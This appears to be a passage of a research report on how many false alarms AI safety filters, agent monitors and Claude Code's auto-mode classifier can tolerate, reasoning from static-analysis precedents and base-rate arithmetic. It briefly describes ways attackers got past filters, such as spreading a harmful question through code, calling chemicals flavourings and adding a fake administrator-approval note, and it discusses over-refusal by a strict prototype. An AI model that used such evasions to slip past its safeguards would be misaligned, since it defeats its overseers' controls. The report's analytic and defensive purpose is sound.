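| First stage of Anthropic's filter | A second classifier | Escalates the exchange | No fixed limit; 5.5% of traffic escalated | A false alarm costs only computing time |

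The limits on false alarms are strictest where an alarm stops work, as it did for Souyris and Delmas at Airbus and does under the compiler rule in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. Where programmers could skip a bad report, Google and Coverity accepted some false alarms, and Facebook's security engineers accepted more. Nobody varied the limit alone, so this ordering has better support than any single number in the table.

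No published limit for certified AI filters seems to draw on static analysis, so we inferred the limits suggested below. Papers on AI filters do set limits, but they give other reasons or none. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) sets a maximum false-block rate of 3% for its safety classifier and reports a rate of 2.7%. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) develops a theory of guarantees for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. It mentions a false-block rate of 10%, but only to illustrate how a developer might state a target.

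### Converting one rate into the other

Coverity's and Google's limits are shares of reports, whereas developers of AI filters usually measure the false-block rate. Converting one into the other requires knowing how common harm is. Let π be the share of inputs that are harmful, t the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-block rate. Out of N inputs, the filter catches Ntπ harmful ones and blocks Nf(1 − π) harmless ones. The false-alarm share is therefore

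f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + tπ].

If this share may be at most d, then

f ≤ [d/(1 − d)] · [tπ/(1 − π)].

The first bracket is the number of false alarms allowed for each true alarm, so a 10% limit allows one false alarm for every nine true ones. The second bracket is the number of harmful inputs caught for each harmless input received.

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 95% of those. A million exchanges then include 100 harmful ones, and the filter catches 95. If at most 10% of blocks can be false, the filter can wrongly block about 11 of the other 999,900 exchanges, a false-block rate of about 0.001%. At a rate of 0.05%, the figure Anthropic reported for its 2026 version, a filter would wrongly block about 500, so 84% of its blocks would be false.

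The result depends heavily on the assumed share of harmful inputs, as the table shows for a filter that catches 95% of them.

| Assumed share of harmful inputs | Highest false-block rate for a 10% false-alarm share | Highest false-block rate for a 30% false-alarm share | False-alarm share if 0.05% of harmless inputs are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.11% | 0.41% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011% | 0.041% | 34% |
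| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0011% | 0.0041% | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00011% | 0.00041% | 98% |

The same filter would be well within Google's 10% limit in the top row and far over it in the bottom row. A company that knows the share of harmful inputs only to within a factor of ten can't convert Google's limit any more precisely.

Network security had the same problem earlier. An analyst has to examine every alarm, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) calculates that typical false-alarm rates and 2011 traffic volumes would require an average of more than 37,000 analysts on each shift.

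### What a harmless user notices

If a person never sends a harmful request, every block they get is a false alarm, whether false alarms make up 10% or 98% of the filter's blocks overall. How often they are blocked matters much more to them than that overall percentage.

Anthropic measured the 0.38% false-block rate per conversation. At that rate, someone who has 50 single-exchange conversations a day would see a false block about every five days, and someone who has five longer conversations a day would see one about every 53 days. At 50 exchanges a day, a rate of 0.05% would mean a false block about every 40 days.

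An average block rate also doesn't show which users are blocked most. In a public collection of chemistry questions, Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter blocked 3.4% of those that Claude itself had not refused. At that rate, a chemist who asked 50 such questions a day would be blocked almost twice daily. A company that wants to keep its users therefore needs to limit the block rate for each subject or profession as well as for all traffic.

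Agents meet filters far more often than people do, because a single task can involve hundreds of steps. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) accordingly defines false-alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. If a task has n steps and the filter checks each independently, this probability is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If false blocks are independent, a 500-step task has about an 85% chance of at least one when the false-block rate is 0.38% per step, and about a 22% chance when the rate is 0.05%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a rate of about 0.002%, or one step in 50,000.

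In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, cites Anthropic's figure of 0.4% for the classifier's false-positive rate on real traffic. If this rate applies to each action, a harmless task of 500 actions has an 87% chance of at least one false block and an average of two, although a false block need not ruin the task.

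According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent usually finds a safer way to continue after a block, or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Three false blocks in a row would occur in only about one such task in 30,000 if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because an agent whose legitimate task resembles an attack will keep proposing similar actions.

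The low rate is also a poor guide to what the classifier misses. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested deliberately ambiguous situations and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because auto mode did not check edits to files.

Blocking an action can change what the agent does next, so a developer cannot predict the effect on whole tasks from the rate per step. Ray ran a small agent 949 times with each of two filters and 949 times without any. One filter blocked 78% of the agent's actions. It cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. The other filter blocked 12% of actions, and the agent still completed 24% of tasks, but 30 attacks succeeded. In a further comparison on 389 matched tasks, the stricter filter prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it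 was on.

### Hard blocks

An AI filter that refuses a request resembles a compiler check that stops the build, so the closest precedent is Google's limit of zero false alarms for such checks. Aviation offers independent support for a strict limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) discusses Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground. Pilots' trust depended on keeping false alarms very rare, because an unnecessary intervention can spoil a mission. The article gives no general limit and leaves developers to study the acceptable rate for each system.

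For a text filter, "near zero" could mean at most one false block a year for someone who has 50 exchanges a day. That is a false-block rate of about 0.005%, a tenth of Anthropic's 0.05%. The one-year period is arbitrary, but users and developers can check whether a filter meets this limit. An agent that must finish 500 steps without interruption needs the stricter limit of 0.002%.

Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data. If a filter blocks none of 150,000 randomly chosen harmless exchanges, its developers can be 95% confident that its false-block rate is below 0.002%. Google could test its compiler checks on two billion lines of code. Kumar and colleagues tested their DistilBERT filter on 120 harmless prompts. Even if it had blocked none of them, they could have concluded only that its false-block rate was below about 2.5%.

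The certified filters described earlier are far from this limit. At the 1.7% false-block rate that Kumar and colleagues measured when guarding against an inserted block of text, a user with 50 exchanges a day would see a false block on most days, and a 500-step task would almost certainly trigger at least one. Better classifiers will help, but the guarantee itself forces a filter to flag harmless requests about bomb shelters along with harmful requests about bombs.

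Developers could follow Google and choose carefully what to block. A filter that flagged only long, specific texts, such as complete instructions for making a weapon, would raise fewer false alarms, because adding 20 tokens to such a text rarely makes it harmless. It would also catch much less harmful text. Alternatively, a certified filter could pass what it flags to another checker, but its guarantee would not cover that checker's decisions.

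Guarantees about the share of harmful actions missed can lead to just as many false alarms. Ray used examples of harmful instructions to choose a threshold that would keep a filter's average miss rate below a target. With a target of 5%, the chosen thresholds made all 23 of the language models he tested as filters block everything. With a target of 10%, a filter based on Google's Gemma 2 missed 1% of the harmful instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

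The small sample explains much of this. Ray had 35 harmful instructions and used about half to choose each threshold. The usual method adds one imaginary miss to allow for chance, so with 17 examples it can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/18, or 5.6%, even if the filter catches all 17. A larger sample would give a less extreme result. But a developer who sets the guarantee first still has to accept whatever false-block rate comes with it, and experience with static analyzers suggests that users may not tolerate that rate.

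### Warnings

The precedents for warnings are Google's limit of 10% false alarms and Coverity's limit of 20 to 30%, which apply to people who read many reports. An employee who reviews flagged conversations is in much the same position as a programmer who reviews possible bugs. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, even a filter with a false-block rate of 0.05% would give that employee a list that is 84% false alarms. The same filter would stay within Coverity's 30% only if at least about one exchange in 800 were harmful. Companies could therefore reserve such warnings for subjects or accounts where harm is more common.

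Claude Code's permission prompts show how people respond when nearly every warning is unnecessary. Outside auto mode, the tool asks the user to approve commands before it runs them, a little like an analyzer that reports every line. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these prompts. It then hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

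Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. The decline during a session still fits Coverity's account of how people lose patience. People were still reading some requests, since users rejected 39% of plans when Claude presented a whole plan for approval. But the experiment cannot confirm a limit of 10 or 30%, because almost every prompt concerned a safe command.

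A warning to an AI model may need a stricter limit than a warning to a person. The models that Lunghi and colleagues tested tended to obey an analyzer even when its warning conflicted with the task, and a false warning that a model always obeys has the same effect as a false block. Lunghi and colleagues recommend that warnings that conflict with the task be removed before the model sees them. Models in their tests benefited most from warnings with a simple local fix, such as replacing an XML parser with a safer one. The models that Liu and Gao asked to review code were much better at rejecting false alarms, so the limit should depend on the model's job.

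### Expert review

People whose job is to investigate alarms can accept a larger share of false ones, as Facebook's security engineers did with Pysa. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found similar shares for monitors that look for unsafe behaviour by AI agents. In four combinations of monitor and test set, between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were false. These shares would be higher in ordinary use if unsafe behaviour is rarer there than in the tests.

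True and false alarms often had similar scores, so raising the monitors' thresholds would not have solved the problem. Yan and colleagues therefore trained a program to put the alarms most likely to be false at the front of the reviewers' queue, without removing any. It learns from examples of behaviour that people have confirmed as safe. When reviewers could examine only 5% of the alarms, the program found a third more false ones than the best earlier method of its kind. A tool that finds false alarms can help a company correct its monitor, though reviewers short of time might prefer to see the likely true alarms first.

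In practice, the number of alarms that staff can handle limits expert review. Suppose a service has a million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them for human review. At five minutes each, the 500 flags would take about 42 hours, a day's work for five or six people. Reviewing the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's first stage escalates would instead take nearly 4,600 hours a day. Staff can therefore review the exchanges that a second classifier also flags, but not everything that a lightweight first stage escalates.

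Expert review justifies a higher share of false alarms only if the reviewer answers quickly or the user can continue in the meantime. Otherwise, a user who has to wait until the next day for a decision is blocked until then.

### The 70% threshold for helpful alerts

Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed human factors experiments on how people work with automated aids that sometimes make mistakes, and concluded that an aid begins to help at a reliability of about 70%. This isn't independent support for Coverity's 30% figure for false alarms, because "reliability" in the review doesn't mean the share of alarms that are true.

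In *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain the calculation. Wickens and Dixon drew on 16 studies for 35 comparisons between people who had an imperfect aid and people who worked without one. They scored a comparison as positive if the aid significantly improved performance and negative if it made performance worse. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63 to 77%).

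Reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including those where it correctly raises no alarm. The hypothetical checker in the first section, which flagged 300 safe operations and 100 real errors out of 10,100, is 97% reliable even though three-quarters of its reports are false. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, an AI filter that never blocks anything is 99.99% reliable. A filter that catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless ones scores slightly lower. Anthropic's prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, would have fallen below the threshold, but almost any filter a company might seriously release would pass.

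Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They got a threshold of 65%, with a much wider interval of 39 to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a threshold.

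They also looked for a threshold in the share of alerts that are correct, the measure closest to Coverity's. They found no reliable relationship between that share and people's performance. The studies were few and covered tasks from baggage screening to flying, so there may be a relationship that they could not detect.

Rein and colleagues assessed a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. The tool scored above 65% when they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below 65% when they gave it none. Whether an AI filter passed such a threshold would also depend on whether evaluators gave it credit for the harmless requests it correctly allowed.

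Even with a threshold for the right measure, we would not know when people give up on an aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) notes that people may keep relying on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Coverity and Google mostly observed whether programmers kept using a tool, not whether it improved their work.

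### Severe harms

Someone designing a filter against biological weapons could object that a 10 or 30% limit is far too strict, because one successful attack might do more damage than a million false blocks. Ray's theory includes a simple version of this argument. If an action is harmful with probability p, and blocking it does not affect what happens later, the best rule is to block it when

λp ≥ w(1 − p),

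where λ is the weight given to a missed harmful action and w the cost of a false block. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false block, the filter should block anything with at least about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. For actions close to that threshold, about 999 blocks in 1,000 would be false.

The objection is right about the false-alarm share. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports a higher tolerance for false alarms about security and privacy, and Google makes a similar exception for critical security problems. There is no good reason to apply Google's limit for code-review comments to a filter against weapons of mass destruction.

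But the severity of a harm justifies only the false blocks that help catch more of it. Anthropic's improved weapons filter refused far less traffic than the prototype and still stopped more of the earlier attacks, so most of the prototype's false blocks had not improved safety. Before accepting more false blocks, a company should show that the stricter filter catches harmful requests that the more lenient one misses, and that escalating the doubtful cases would not work as well.

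### Attackers who adapt

People who want harmful answers change their requests to get past a filter, whereas programming errors do not change in response to an analyzer. Ray added a 16-token note to harmful instructions, claiming that an administrator had already approved them. With the blocking threshold unchanged, the share of harmful instructions missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 models. Misses also raise the share of blocks that are false alarms. In the earlier example, if attackers cut the share of harmful exchanges caught from 95% to 50%, the false-alarm share rises from 84% to 91%, even though the filter blocks no more harmless exchanges than before.

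A filter can miss fewer harmful requests by blocking more. But Ray shows that if attackers can give harmful requests the same scores as harmless ones across the whole range, a filter that relies on those scores can avoid every miss only by blocking everything. Static analysis has no direct counterpart to this problem. A false-alarm limit that suits today's attacks may also leave a filter too weak against future ones.

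A company can instead keep the limit and improve the filter. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers got past Anthropic's older design by scattering a harmful question across a piece of computer code, or by having Claude refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. To compare this design with the newer one, which reads request and answer together, they set the thresholds of both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against the new one. The new design's rate was less than half as high, though with so few weaknesses the difference could be due to chance. The new filter also refused less real traffic, so the improvement did not make things worse for harmless users.

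A certificate has the advantage of also covering changes that no attacker has thought of yet. That may justify some extra false blocks, but only if attackers would otherwise use such changes and cannot reword the request instead.

### Users who cannot switch the filter off

User tolerance, the main lesson of Coverity's experience, also matters for AI filters. Claude users cannot turn off the weapons filter the way programmers who were tired of FindBugs could stop running it, but they can leave, as the engineer who took his security work to GLM 5.3 did.

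Many AI users switch checks off when they can. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing checks in response to constant prompts. About 10% of Gusto's sessions then included at least one block, and the company kept auto mode on. The users who switched checks off were avoiding prompts rather than blocks, but Google saw the same pattern with compiler warnings.

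Customers leaving over an AI filter are harder to notice than programmers disabling an analyzer, because the filter's owner may never learn why they left. Google found faults in its checkers because programmers could click "Not useful". A similar button on refusals would at least record complaints from the people who stay.

### Language without a specification

Airbus reached zero false alarms because Astrée's developers could study one family of programs until they understood what caused each one. A general text filter can't be expected to reach zero false blocks in the same sense, because people can ask a chatbot anything and they disagree about what counts as harmful. A certificate does not bring the filter closer to zero.

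Some rules for AI agents are much more exact. Ray describes an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. One rule limits how much it may transfer to each recipient in a day, and another forbids it to send anything after the user withdraws access. A program can enforce both with a few counters and a reliable clock. Ray proves that such a program can stop every violation without blocking any permitted action. For rules like these, Airbus's limit of zero is reasonable. A rule against emailing personal information to strangers is different, because a fallible model has to judge what counts as personal information.

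Exact filters also have limits. A filter that must decide whether to allow each action before it happens cannot ensure that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it cannot take back a payment or know what will come later. If the language for writing rules is too powerful, no algorithm can always tell whether a rule could be broken, for much the same reason that no program analyzer can be perfect. Ray avoids this problem by restricting the language, much as Astrée accepts only some C programs. The restricted language can still express rules about spending caps and withdrawn access.

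Specialisation also takes continuing work, as it did at Airbus. Claude Code offers a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions without a classifier judging each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure it for every new capability.
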